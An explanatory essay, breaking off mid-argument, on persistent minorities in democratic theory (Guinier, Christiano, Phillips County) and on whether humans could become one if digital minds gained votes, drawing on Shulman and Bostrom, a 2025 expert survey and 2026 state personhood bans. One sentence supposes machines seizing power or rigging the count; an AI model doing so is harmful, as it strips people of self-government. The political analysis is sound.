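# Persistent minorities in democratic theory and humans outvoted by digital majorities

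## What is a persistent minority, and how could humans become one?

A persistent minority is a group whose members have equal votes but are outvoted on all or nearly all issues over a long period because of a lasting division in their society, such as one of language, race, religion or region. This can happen without any cheating, so political theorists disagree about what is wrong with the group's position, and some doubt that anything is. Two of the best-known accounts, by the legal scholar Lani Guinier and the philosopher Thomas Christiano, concern groups of people within a country. If computer systems with minds ever exist in large numbers and hold votes, the same question would arise about human beings as a whole.

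### Two towns with the same rule

A hypothetical town of 100 voters settles 20 yes-or-no questions in a year, such as whether to build a bypass, let shops open on Sundays or give the school a new roof. Each voter has one vote on each question, and the larger side wins. Thirty of the voters speak a second language at home and always vote as a bloc. To reach a majority of 51, the bloc needs the votes of 21 of the other 70.

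In one version, the mixed town, the other 70 disagree among themselves and divide differently on each question. At least 21 of them side with the thirty on twelve questions, so the thirty win those and lose the other eight. In another version, the divided town, the 70 also vote alike, so the thirty lose all 20 questions, including the bypass and the shops, by 70 to 30. Both towns have the same voting rule and an honest count, so someone who read only the rules could not tell them apart.

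The thirty in the mixed town are ordinary losers on eight occasions, meaning that they wanted the other outcome and have a real prospect of winning some other time. The thirty in the divided town are a persistent minority. A group counts as one only if its defeats come from a lasting division. A run of defeats is not enough, since a party that loses six close votes after six bad campaigns may well win the seventh.

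Constant defeat is also different from oppression. A majority oppresses a minority when it uses its power to do the minority serious wrong, for instance by seizing its property or banning its worship. Democracy Web's *Majority Rule, Minority Rights* reproduces a passage in which Alexis de Tocqueville expresses this fear, asking why a majority might not wrong its adversaries if one man with absolute power might. A group can suffer either misfortune without the other. The 30 in the mixed town win 12 of 20 votes, but they could lose their homes through one of their eight defeats. The 30 in the divided town are a persistent minority, but they are not oppressed if the majority does nothing worse with its victories than build an ugly bypass, and perhaps even pays for a library in their language.

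A disenfranchised group differs from a persistent minority because it lacks the right to vote. If the town struck the thirty off the roll, the results would be 70 to 0 instead of 70 to 30, and every policy might stay the same, but the thirty would have a simpler complaint, that the town had left them out. Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Democracy* treats exclusion as part of a "boundary question" about who may take part in collective decisions. This covers how many of a unit's members must have a say, whether outsiders can ever claim one, and where the unit's borders lie. A persistent minority already has the vote, which can be worth a good deal even to a group that is heavily outnumbered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites evidence that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965.

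### Majority rule and fair procedure

Under majority rule, the option with more than half the votes wins. On a yes-or-no question the rule is also winner-take-all, meaning that the side with most votes gets everything at stake and the other side gets nothing. Such a procedure is fair, in the usual minimal sense, if everyone has an equal vote, people are free to speak, organise and stand for office, and officials count honestly. The divided town meets all these conditions, but theorists can ask for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the equality that defines democracy may be merely formal, with one vote per person, or may extend to the discussion and coalition building that come before the vote. It is much less clear that the 30 have this deeper equality if the 70 never need them as partners.

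In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae gave one reason to accept majority rule. Suppose that on each question every voter is as likely to favour one option as the other. The Rae–Taylor theorem states that majority rule then maximises each voter's expected utility, which here means her chance of getting the outcome she voted for. For 100 voters who decide independently, with ties broken by a coin toss, that chance is about 54 percent. It is only slightly above half because one vote in a hundred rarely decides the outcome. If any change required 67 votes instead, almost nothing would pass, and the chance would drop to roughly 50 percent, because each voter would get her way when she preferred things as they were.

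The argument assumes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that people do not know how often they will be in the majority or the minority. In the divided town they know exactly, because seventy voters always succeed and thirty never do. The average success rate is 70 percent, well above the 54 percent in Rae's own case, but this higher average gives the thirty no reason to favor majority rule.

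The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what decision rule self-interested people would agree to in advance, and their answer has a similar limit. In their account, each person weighs the harm others could do to her without her consent against the time and effort of bargaining, which grow as the rule approaches unanimity. The best compromise is something close to majority rule. But they assumed a society something like the mixed town, in which people do not divide into groups with strongly opposed interests and everyone is unsure enough about the distant future for their interests to converge.

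Another defence of democracy, based on liberty, holds that people have a right to govern their own lives and therefore a right to an equal voice in the laws they share. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* notes that anyone who opposes a decision ends up living under terms that others imposed, so liberty, taken strictly, requires unanimity, which is rare on major questions. This argument is of little use to the thirty because it counts against every defeat, including the eight in the mixed town, and so does not identify what is special about losing all 20.

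### Why digital minds could outnumber humans

A digital mind is a computer system with mental states that matter morally. It might be an artificial intelligence or an emulation, which is a program that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Digital minds would form a digital majority if they held more than half the votes in a polity they shared with humans.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is the usual starting point for thinking about how numerous digital minds could become. It observes that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that manufacturers will keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A copied mind is an adult immediately, while a human baby takes nine months to arrive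 and many years to grow up. Suppose a country has a million human voters and 1,000 digital minds. After ten doublings, it would have 1,024,000 digital minds, which would take ten years if their population doubled every year and ten months if it doubled every month.

Running costs also suggest that digital minds could outnumber humans. Digital minds don't need human housing, food or transport, and Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for one to become much cheaper than the upkeep of a human brain and body. In their hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to one. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than people do, or more. This would not add voters, but it would give a digital population the equivalent of centuries to argue and organise between elections.

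Shulman and Bostrom write that if digital minds formed an enormous supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. They also think that mass production of digital workers could push wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which is too little for a human to live on. People would then depend on what they own or on public payments such as a basic income, and the digital majority would set the terms of both. Digital minds would also have a claim to those payments, and a basic income paid equally to every mind in a population that keeps multiplying would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

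Shulman and Bostrom present that outcome as a reason to reform norms and institutions in advance, not as a recommendation. They doubt that votes should be allotted by number of copies, which is a separate dispute. They also think humans could do very well as a small minority. If digital minds made the world astronomically richer, a settlement that left humans 0.01 percent of all resources might be, from an ordinary human point of view, more than 90 percent as good as having everything. Humans in that world could lose every vote and still live in great comfort, like the thirty with their library. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a settlement would be hard to keep in force once humans were vastly outnumbered.

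### What experts expected in 2025

The most direct evidence of how likely any of this is comes from a survey of opinion, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025). In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 who claimed no particular expertise. The survey defined digital minds more narrowly than the definition above, including only computer systems that are capable of subjective experience and that a person could benefit or harm at least roughly as much as a typical human.

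The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median estimate that one would exist was 20 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. Many who wrote comments had allowed for a catastrophe happening first.

Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040. They asked how long all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity (the capacity to fare well or badly) of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year to match a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion, but opinions varied widely. The mean answer for a billion was 89 years, even excluding people who answered "never", because a few respondents expected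 growth to take centuries.

Elections count voters, so the total welfare capacity of digital minds would not determine how many votes they had. A few minds with immense capacities could supply the same total as a billion with modest ones. But most respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times the human capacity would contribute much within ten years, which suggests that they pictured growth coming mainly from an increase in the number of minds. Caviola and Saad did not specify what counts as one digital mind because they found no suitable criterion, but registering digital minds to vote would require one.

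The respondents were much more cautious about rights. The median respondent expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, 60 percent of citizens would believe that digital minds exist, 50 percent would favour protecting them from harm, and 30 percent would favour civil rights beyond that protection. Of the fifty people who answered the question on civil rights, only a tenth foresaw majority support. The question gave self-ownership, not the vote, as its example of a civil right, and public support for giving digital minds the vote could easily be lower. However, the median respondent saw a 70 percent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim civil rights of some kind, such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote.

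These are guesses about matters without precedent, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important. Taken together, the medians suggest that digital minds would multiply quickly but gain rights slowly. If a country eventually gave them the vote, they might already outnumber its people many times over. Humans would then become a minority of the electorate on the day the law changed, rather than gradually over several elections.

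### The legal position in late 2026

No AI system has the right to vote. Under American law, AI systems are not legal persons and so have no rights or duties of their own, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Legal personhood alone would not give them the vote. Corporations are legal persons that own property and sign contracts, but they do not vote.

Several American states have moved to keep things this way. Idaho banned legal personhood for AI in 2022, though its legislators were more worried about lawsuits on behalf of rivers and animals. North Dakota followed in 2023 with House Bill No. 1361, which removed artificial intelligence from the definition of "person". The Utah Legislature (2024) barred every governmental entity in the state from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. Tennessee joined them in April 2026, according to the bill tracker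 FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Its sponsors were thinking partly of elections. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions candidates in Wyoming and abroad who tried to run AI systems for public office.

Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to AI Frontiers. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on it after 21 April. Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel announced another in September (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026). As of November, Hoel and Aguirre counted "at least four" states with a ban in force (*The Rights Monster*, 2026). They support denying AI personhood, and they call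 the situation unstable, partly because Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run on its own.

The bans are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal. AI Frontiers calls them premature and too broad, but agrees with one of the concerns behind them, that a single company could create very large numbers of digital "persons" with votes. It suggests that banning only AI voting would address that danger better.

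### What has to be true for humans to become a persistent minority

Humans would become a persistent minority only if several conditions held, each of them open to doubt. Some computer systems would have to be digital minds, or enough people would have to believe that they were. Researchers are divided on this. Hoel and Aguirre argue that present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, while Anthropic, as quoted in The Regulatory Review, calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain". A polity would then have to let digital minds vote in the same elections as humans and on equal terms, and they would have to hold more than half the votes. The elections would also have to stay fair. If machines seized power or rigged the count, humans would have a more familiar grievance than that of a persistent minority.

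The last condition is that digital minds vote together, against what most humans want, on nearly everything and for a long time. Outnumbering humans does not guarantee this, because digital minds might disagree with one another as much as people do. The thirty in the mixed town were outnumbered by more than two to one but still won 12 votes out of 20.

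## What did Guinier object to in winner-take-all majority rule?

Lani Guinier held that majority rule is fair where majorities shift, as they do in the mixed town, and unfair where one side always wins. She came to this view as a lawyer who spent most of the 1980s bringing voting rights cases for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation. She then became a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Her main subject was the position of Black Americans where white voters outnumbered them and voted as a bloc. In April 1993 President Clinton nominated her to run the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, and opponents of her articles called her a "quota queen". Clinton withdrew the nomination on 3 June, as Lewyn (1994) recounts in *How Radical Is Lani Guinier?*. The next year Guinier published the articles as a book, *The Tyranny of the Majority*.

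### Why majorities have to shift

A winner-take-all rule can give 51 percent of the voters all of the power. Guinier thought this was sometimes acceptable, and in *The Tyranny of the Majority*, a 1994 talk with the same title as her book, she took her account of when from James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution. On this account, people can trust a majority with full power if it will govern for everyone, and self-interest leads it to do so. Some of its supporters may defect, and today's minority may form the next government. The majority therefore has a reason to follow the golden rule and treat the losers as it would like them to treat it later. In a passage of the book that Lewyn quotes, Guinier calls this the "rule of shifting majorities".

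A majority has a selfish reason for restraint only if its supporters might defect. If they never leave, it has nothing to fear from the next election. It may still behave well out of decency, but elections no longer give it a reason to. Guinier called the result majority tyranny, meaning rule by a majority on its own behalf. In this sense a majority can be tyrannical without seizing anyone's property or banning anyone's worship.

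A review of the book in Boston Review gives an example of how defection protects a minority. A district has 80 white voters, of whom 45 are Democrats and 35 are Republicans, and 20 Black voters. Neither party has a majority, so each has a reason to court the Black voters. The Democrats need six of them and the Republicans need 16. Racial polarisation removes that reason. If a promise wins the Democrats six Black votes but loses them ten white ones, they end up with 41 votes instead of 45, so they won't make the promise. White voters still disagree with one another on many issues, but an open alliance with Black voters would lose either party more votes than it gained.

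### Who represents the losers?

Americans elect most of their legislators in separate districts, so defenders of winner-take-all can also argue that people who lose in one district may have like-minded representatives from others. A Republican in a Democratic city, for instance, can rely on Republicans from the suburbs to argue for lower taxes. In an interview, *51% of the Vote Should Not Mean 100% of Power*, Guinier called this virtual representation. A related defence is that a representative also serves the people who voted against her, because residents of one place have interests in common. Guinier's example was that Pennsylvania's two senators would look after certain interests she had as a resident, whether or not she had voted for them.

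Guinier thought both defences fail against a permanent majority. If the same group wins in every district, the losers have no like-minded representative anywhere. They have to rely on the golden rule, which a permanent majority has no selfish reason to follow.

Guinier's 1991 article *The Triumph of Tokenism* adds that one group's representatives can represent another group only if the two groups want much the same things. It also cites research finding that members of the House of Representatives responded most to their most supportive constituents. Abigail Thernstrom, a critic of race-conscious districting, had defended a colour-blind version of virtual representation, in which legislators who do not discriminate will respond to all their constituents. Guinier replied that this reduces voting to something a person does alone, where one vote hardly matters. She argued that people influence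 policy by voting in groups, and that a theory that ignores those groups cannot be used to identify which of them never have any influence.

### Phillips County, Arkansas

Guinier worked out much of this after losing a case in Phillips County, a poor farming county on the Mississippi. The 1980 census counted 34,772 residents, 53 percent of them Black, according to the court opinions in LDF's *Whitfield v. Clinton Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (1990). But Black residents were younger on average and made up only 47 percent of the voting-age population. Guinier put their share of the electorate at 44 percent.

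The county had six countywide offices, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (1990). Under a 1939 amendment to the Arkansas constitution, a candidate needed more than half the votes in a primary to become a party's nominee. If no one got more than half, the top two met in a runoff two weeks later. The Democratic nominee won most general elections, so the Democratic primary usually decided who held office.

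White voters often divided among several white candidates in the first round, so a Black candidate could come first with about 44 percent of the vote. In the runoff, white voters united behind the remaining white candidate. Within two years, four Black candidates came first in the opening round, and all four lost the runoff. LDF's expert studied 15 elections held since 1984 and found that, on average, more than 94 percent of Black voters supported Black candidates, while in most countywide races virtually no white voters did. No Black candidate had won a countywide office since the turn of the century.

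White residents who defected could face severe retaliation. Sam Whitfield, who had led in one of the first rounds, testified that a white candidate who had come third had called him the best qualified candidate, but said that a white farmer whose wife taught school could not support him publicly and remain in the county. A white Republican testified that he went out of curiosity to hear Jesse Jackson speak and came home to find neighbours surrounding his house and demanding to know why he had gone.

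Whitfield and other Black residents sued in 1986 under the Voting Rights Act. Since 1982, the Act had prohibited rules that give a racial minority less opportunity than others to elect the candidates it prefers, even if no one intended that result. The trial judge agreed that voting was extremely polarised but ruled against them. He wrote that majority rule lies at the heart of the American political system and that runoffs encourage different groups to build coalitions. An appeal panel reversed his decision in December 1989, but the full appeal court split five to five in May 1990, which left the judge's decision standing. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Justice Department had advised despite "significant doubts" about how the judge had applied the law.

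The judge had a fair point about neutrality, which Judge Bright repeated in his dissent from the panel decision in *Whitfield v. Democratic Party of Arkansas*. Black residents were a majority in some of the county's smaller districts, where a runoff could just as easily stop a lone white candidate from winning on a split Black vote. The judge's hope for coalitions is less convincing, because a runoff rewards candidates for seeking votes across a division only if enough voters on the other side are willing to support them, and in four runoffs too few had been.

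Black residents of Phillips County also had trouble getting to the polls, so the county is not a pure example of a persistent minority. Guinier reported that 40 percent of them had no access to a car, truck or van, compared with 10 percent of white residents, in a county with no public transport and with some polling places 12 to 15 miles apart. Officials moved polling places in Black neighbourhoods about eleven times in two years and announced the changes in a newspaper that went out the day before the vote. Better access might have raised the Black share of the electorate from 44 percent to 47, but voting was so polarised that Black voters would still have lost every runoff.

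### Taking turns

Without the runoff, Black candidates could have won whenever white voters split their votes. But a candidate who won with 44 percent of the vote would have held the whole office, and the other 56 percent would have had no share in it. Guinier came to want a different principle, which she explained with a story about her son Nicholas. When he was four, they read a children's magazine in which six children vote on a game. Four want to play tag and two want to play hide-and-seek. She asked him which game the children would play, and he said both, starting with tag.

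Taking turns means a minority should get its way some of the time. In *Tests of Political Fairness*, Guinier equated it with proportionality, meaning a group's share of decisions should roughly match its share of the people. For elections she favoured cumulative voting, which lets a voter give several votes to one candidate. Briffault explains in *Lani Guinier and the Dilemmas of American Democracy* that the majority would still win most of the time. He also notes that her idea goes far beyond a bill of rights, which removes only a few subjects, such as worship, from the majority's control. Guinier wanted the majority to share power over ordinary government business, such as roads and budgets.

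If the divided town took turns in proportion to numbers, the thirty would win six of the 20 questions, perhaps including the bypass, instead of none. The thirty in the mixed town win 12 without any special rule, because other people need their votes. In this example, taking turns makes up for only half of what the thirty in the divided town lose by not being needed as allies.

### Outvoted again inside the legislature

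By the late 1980s the usual remedy for polarised voting was to draw some districts with a Black majority, so that Black voters could elect representatives of their choice. Lewyn gives the example of a 59 percent white city with six council seats. If everyone in the city votes on every seat, white voters win all six. If the city is divided into districts, Black neighbourhoods will probably win one or two. Guinier thought such districts were better than nothing, but she argued in 1991 that they move the problem from elections to the council, where two Black members can lose every vote by four to two.

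Some scholars expected legislators to do better than voters, since people who work together may lose their prejudices or at least trade votes. Guinier disagreed, partly on evidence from the Arkansas legislature. In another lawsuit, Black members from the state's four majority-Black districts testified that they had little effect there. One could make no progress with bills on housing, education or teenage pregnancy and had settled for trying to stop bad legislation. The court found that Black members had difficulty getting white colleagues to co-sponsor some bills of interest to Black voters, and that some white members sent Black constituents who asked them for help to Black legislators from other districts.

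Guinier also used research on juries. When a jury can decide by majority vote, the larger side can reach a verdict without answering the dissenters. One well-known study found that a minority view usually affected the verdict only if four or five of the 12 jurors held it at the start. Other experiments suggested that a dissenter resists pressure much better with even one ally. Juries are an imperfect comparison, because jurors decide a single case, while legislators have years to trade favours. But trading requires a willing partner, and a white legislator who helped pass a "Black" bill risked trouble with white voters.

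Majority-Black districts could even weaken Black influence, because concentrating Black voters in a few districts gives representatives from the others less reason to care what Black voters want. Briffault adds that minority members are more likely to be isolated on a small local council than in Congress, where seniority and the committee system give them some standing.

For these reasons Guinier wanted courts, in unusual cases, to change how legislatures themselves vote. A court might require more than a simple majority for some decisions, or give minority members a veto on issues critical to the people they represent. These were her most disputed proposals.

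### Criticisms and replies

A reviewer in The New Republic objected that Guinier never clearly defined a permanent loser and overstated how alike the members of a racial group are. White Americans disagree about race, and Black Americans disagree about crime and welfare. Everyone also belongs to many groups, and a person who always loses as a stamp collector may often win as a Catholic or a stockholder. Pharmacists and post office workers seldom elect one of their own, but they can join coalitions. The reviewer considered three reasons why Black Americans might be unable to do the same: prejudice that shuts them out of coalitions, interests opposed to those of white people, and racial bloc voting. He accepted that each existed to some extent but doubted that they were widespread enough to support Guinier's general conclusions.

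Guinier replied that no official would have to sort people into groups. "The voters make that decision by the way they cast their ballots," she wrote of proportional systems. Under cumulative voting, plumbers could elect a representative if enough of them thought of themselves mainly as plumbers. Arthur Eisenberg, a civil liberties lawyer, defended her on similar grounds in *The Millian Thoughts of Lani Guinier*, arguing that her reforms protect people with minority opinions regardless of race and keep majority rule. These replies support her remedies better than her diagnosis, because someone still has to study how people vote in a particular place to show that a group always loses there. LDF had done this in Phillips County. Guinier did not claim to have done it for the whole United States, and she told her audience in 1994 that she was not offering a cure for American democracy everywhere.

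The political scientist Mark Graber thought Guinier had departed from Madison. In *Conflicting Representations* (1996), he described Madison's representatives as trustees free to deliberate about justice and the public good, and Guinier's as delegates bound closely to their voters' wishes. Madison wanted institutions that reduce the influence of prejudice, but Graber argued that a proportional system gives every prejudice seats in line with its support. He cited polls in which about half of Americans said the country had gone too far in pushing equal rights, and warned that proportional representation might strengthen extreme racists more than supporters of racial justice. Delegates would also be less free than trustees to support policies fairer than their constituents wanted.

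Guinier's 1991 article contains a partial answer to Graber. Deliberation requires people to take part as equals, and a majority that can win without listening to the minority may not deliberate with it. Graber's trustees would therefore help only if they listened, which was not the experience of Black members in Arkansas. His point about numbers is harder to answer, because giving every minority a turn means giving one to a minority that wants to do harm.

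The proposals for legislatures raised a more practical difficulty. Briffault agreed that majority rule can become tyranny where a deep and lasting division leaves some people with no chance of ever joining the majority. But he thought courts could not police voting inside legislatures without a great deal of outside interference, and he doubted they could do it without judging the resulting policies. To enforce a minority veto, for example, a judge would have to decide which issues specially concern the minority. The New Republic's reviewer doubted that anyone could do this for welfare or criminal sentencing, where it is unclear even which policy serves Black Americans best. More recently, *When Should the Majority Rule?* (2025) warned that limits on electoral majorities can subvert democracy as well as protect it.

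Guinier meant her remedies for extreme cases of local discrimination, and they had some precedent. The Reagan administration had approved a supermajority rule for Mobile, Alabama, after proven abuses there. A supermajority rule that covers all decisions is easier for courts to apply than a veto, because nobody has to decide which issues qualify. But it also makes every existing policy harder to change, including those the minority most wants to end.

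### Does the argument need prejudice?

Guinier's main cases involve racial prejudice, but her argument about shifting majorities would still apply to a digital majority that felt no hostility towards humans. A majority loses its selfish reason for restraint when nobody defects from it, and prejudice is only one thing that can prevent defection. In a passage that Lewyn quotes, Guinier extended her complaint beyond racial groups to "any significant group of people" who can never expect to win.

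Different needs could have the same effect as prejudice. Suppose digital voters wish humans well but always want more land and electricity for data centres, while humans want the land for farms and houses. If no digital voter ever sided with the humans, the digital majority would be as secure as the white majority in Phillips County. If it also grew by copying, it would become more secure with every election, because more digital voters would have to defect for the humans to win.

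Her account of legislatures applies less easily to digital majorities, since much of it rests on evidence about stigma. Human members of a mostly digital parliament might get a courteous hearing and sometimes change minds. The New Republic's point about overlapping interests also applies. Humans and digital minds might both want peace and honest courts, and humans would win on those questions without needing a turn.

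The principle of taking turns applies even when the majority is neither prejudiced nor badly behaved. The four children who wanted tag may have been very fond of the other two, but Nicholas still thought the two should get their game. By the same reasoning, even a kind digital majority would owe humans some of the decisions, though not many if turns were given in proportion to numbers. The country in the earlier example has a million human voters and 1,000 digital minds. After 20 doublings it would have more than a billion digital minds, and humans would be due about one decision in 1,050. If the country settled 20 questions a year, humans would wait more than fifty years for each turn.

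## Why does Christiano think constant defeat weakens a democracy's authority?

Guinier argued that a majority that cannot lose has no selfish reason to treat the minority well. The philosopher Thomas Christiano asks instead why people who lose a vote should obey the result. They usually think the winners made a mistake, yet they are still expected to pay the tax or follow the rule. In *The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2008) argues that they normally have a duty to do so because democratic government treats them as equals, but that a democracy's authority weakens when the same people lose nearly every time.

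### Why everyone should have an equal say

Christiano begins with the principle that justice requires a society to advance everyone's interests equally. This principle is too general to determine how much tax a shopkeeper owes. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a state therefore has to settle in practice what justice requires by issuing public rules. Someone must decide what those rules will be, and people disagree about that even when they all accept the principle.

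Christiano traces the disagreement to general facts about human judgement. People differ in their talents and upbringing, and they make mistakes about both morality and facts. They are also biased towards their own interests, which they understand better than other people's and tend to weigh more heavily. A farmer may sincerely believe that the town needs no bypass, but she might believe otherwise if the road did not cross her field.

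Because of these facts, each person has certain interests in how the group makes its decisions. One is in correcting other people's bias, since a group that can impose its beliefs on everyone else will probably put its own interests first, even if it does not mean to. Another is in being at home in the world, which Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, describes as a sense of fit, connection and meaning in the larger society, and not only in the clubs and churches a person chooses to join. People also have an interest in being recognised as equals. Christiano considers all of these interests fundamental, because someone who is denied them is unlikely to succeed in much else.

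These interests support an equal say only if people have roughly equal stakes in the decisions. Christiano thinks they do if they share what he calls a common world, in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. Modern states tend to create common worlds, because everyone in them depends on the same laws, courts, schools and public works. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) suggested that the description fits 80 to 90 percent of the population in many political societies. He added that a common world is enough to make democracy inherently just, but that other arrangements with equal stakes might do so too.

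The last step is the principle of public equality, which requires institutions to treat people visibly as equals. People disagree about what a fair tax would be, so a tax may be fair without anyone being able to see that it is. But they can all see that each of them has one vote. Christiano argues that democracy gives people who disagree about policy a form of equal treatment they can all recognise. He defends freedom of conscience, freedom of association and a minimum income on the same principle.

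### When losers should obey, and when they need not

Suppose the town's majority refuses to pay for a new school roof because it wrongly believes the old one is sound. Christiano thinks the losers should still accept the decision, because everyone had an equal say. That reason does not depend on what the town decided. Some unjust laws bind people in the same way, provided they do not violate public equality.

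A law violates public equality if it takes away some citizens' votes or their freedom of worship. The assembly openly treats those citizens as inferiors, so it cannot claim the authority that comes from treating people as equals. Christiano says the authority of such a law is undercut, meaning that none is left to weigh against other considerations. He compares such a law to a promise to do something seriously immoral, which may never have bound anyone.

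Brettschneider (2011), in *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority*, instead compares a bad law to a promise broken for good reason. Someone on her way to meet a friend for coffee is right to stop and help at an accident, but the promise still counts for something, and she owes her friend an apology. Brettschneider thinks a bad law likewise keeps some authority if an elected assembly passed it, even when a court is right to strike it down. Christiano replied with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried some authority, that authority could outweigh a wrong this small and the law would have to stand, though Christiano thinks it clearly should not.

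### A minority that nobody has wronged

The majority in the divided town, by contrast, respects everyone's rights and votes for what it sincerely believes to be just, but its beliefs reflect its own experience, and the thirty disagree with nearly all of them. Christiano calls this "the pure problem of persistent minorities", to distinguish it from cases in which a majority tyrannises a minority. *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In* (Holder, 2011) quotes the features Christiano considers typical. The groups differ in ways that matter greatly to their members and affect many issues. Their preferences conflict, so each could get some of what it wants only through compromise, but one group or combination of groups can win without compromising.

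Christiano argues that equal votes do not serve the interests of constant losers as they should. Su (2019) summarises his reasons in *How to Justify Democracy to the “Constant Losers”*. Constant losers cannot correct laws that reflect the majority's bias, and they do not feel at home under rules whose purpose they rarely share. Nobody needs to persuade them, so nobody answers their arguments, and they learn little from public debate. They also see the majority repeatedly disregard their aims, which suggests that it does not consider them equals.

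Christiano concludes that a persistent minority "in effect lacks the means for affecting law and policy". He reasons that striking the thirty off the electoral roll would violate public equality because it would damage the same interests, and that a system in which they keep their votes but suffer much the same damage therefore violates it too.

Christiano thinks indigenous peoples in countries such as Canada are among the clearest recent cases of persistent minorities. Holder objects that being outnumbered is only part of what happened to these peoples. Canadian governments removed indigenous children from their families and made the potlatch, a ceremonial feast, a crime in British Columbia. Holder argues that the purpose was to weaken communities that had governed themselves. The Saanich First Nations in British Columbia, for example, had a common world long before the Canadian state existed.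 She thinks the Saanich suffer a double injustice, because outsiders with no right to vote on the use of Saanich land do so anyway and then outvote them.

Christiano agreed that conquest violates public equality and that the injustice to indigenous peoples continues. He proposed the same remedies as for persistent minorities in general, partial self-government or strong rights of consultation, and noted that international law on indigenous peoples takes a similar approach. His remedies may well be right, but Holder's evidence shows that indigenous peoples are a poor example of the harm done by constantly losing votes, because much else had gone wrong, as it had in Phillips County.

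### How much must a minority get?

Christiano first addressed this question in a 1994 paper, *Democratic Equality and the Problem of Persistent Minorities*. According to Su, he rejected the idea of a complete standard for fair outcomes. People disagree about which outcomes are fair and keep revising their views of what is good for them, so no institution could measure every group's success and distribute victories accordingly. But we can see that a group gets nothing without having a complete standard. Similarly, Su says, it is hard to tell whether a president flourishes more than a carpenter, but easy to see that a starving person is not flourishing.

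In *The Constitution of Equality* Christiano conceded that equal votes, liberal rights and an economic minimum cannot by themselves sustain a democracy's authority when there is a persistent minority. He proposed a minimum outcome standard, under which a group suffers injustice if the satisfaction of its interests falls below some threshold. This standard is much less demanding than Guinier's principle of taking turns, because it sets a floor and does not require that a group win in proportion to its numbers.

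Christiano also held that meeting the standard is not enough. A dictator could give the thirty their bypass, their Sunday shops and a library, and still violate public equality because nobody else would have a say.

It is less clear whether the threshold measures how well the members of a group live or how often they get their way. Su understands it as a minimum level of preference satisfaction, which is closer to getting one's way. In 2011 Christiano wrote that every significant group must have "some minimum of input", which differs from both. Suppose the seventy, out of kindness, vote every year to pay for the library. The thirty's interests might be well satisfied even though nothing they said or did affected the decision. That could meet a standard about interests but not one about input.

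### Which laws lose authority, and for whom?

Christiano thinks a law that violates someone's rights loses its authority, while the assembly's other laws keep theirs. A persistent minority is harder to deal with because no single law causes the problem. The seventy were entitled to make each of the 20 decisions, and the problem appears only when the decisions are considered together.

The publisher's description of Christiano's book similarly places violations of democratic and liberal rights beyond a democracy's legitimate authority, but describes persistent minorities and the lack of a basic minimum as weakening that authority. On the economic minimum, Ten explains that an assembly that leaves people destitute has failed to do something it should have done. This failure cannot be traced to one piece of legislation, so it weakens the assembly's authority in general. The same reasoning seems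 to apply to the thirty. They would have a weaker duty to obey the town's decisions as a whole, but no special reason to defy the one about Sunday shops.

Ten finds Christiano unclear about whose duties weaken. One passage in the book suggests that mainly the victims' duties do, since people without an assured minimum or protected rights need not grant the assembly as extensive a right to rule as others do. Ten thinks the assembly's authority should weaken over every citizen, because it acts in the name of all of them. If he is right, the seventy would also have a weaker duty to obey laws they had voted for. That seems odd, and it is simpler to say that the town has a weaker claim on the thirty.

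Even then, the thirty might have good practical reasons to obey, for instance if disobedience would damage the legal system that protects them. Christiano also warned that a democracy's failings do not show that another form of government would do better. He cited statistical studies in which strong democracies protected basic rights better than authoritarian states did. If a majority might abuse a minority, he argued, it is hard to see how giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably help. He thought only the most severe, widespread and unavoidable violations would destroy a democracy's authority altogether.

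Christiano was confident in democracy partly because passing a law requires winning over people with different views, which tends to filter out the worst proposals. The divided town lacks this filter because the seventy can pass anything without the thirty.

### Ten's objections and Christiano's reply

Ten argued that the minimum outcome standard undermines the structure of Christiano's theory. Christiano had separated the fairness of a vote from the justice of its result, so that a fair vote could bind people to a bad law. Under the new standard, a bad enough result for one group can reduce the vote's authority. Ten accepted judging democracies by their results, and suggested choosing the democratic procedure that produces the fewest grave injustices, even if that meant a partly unelected upper house or extra votes for some people.

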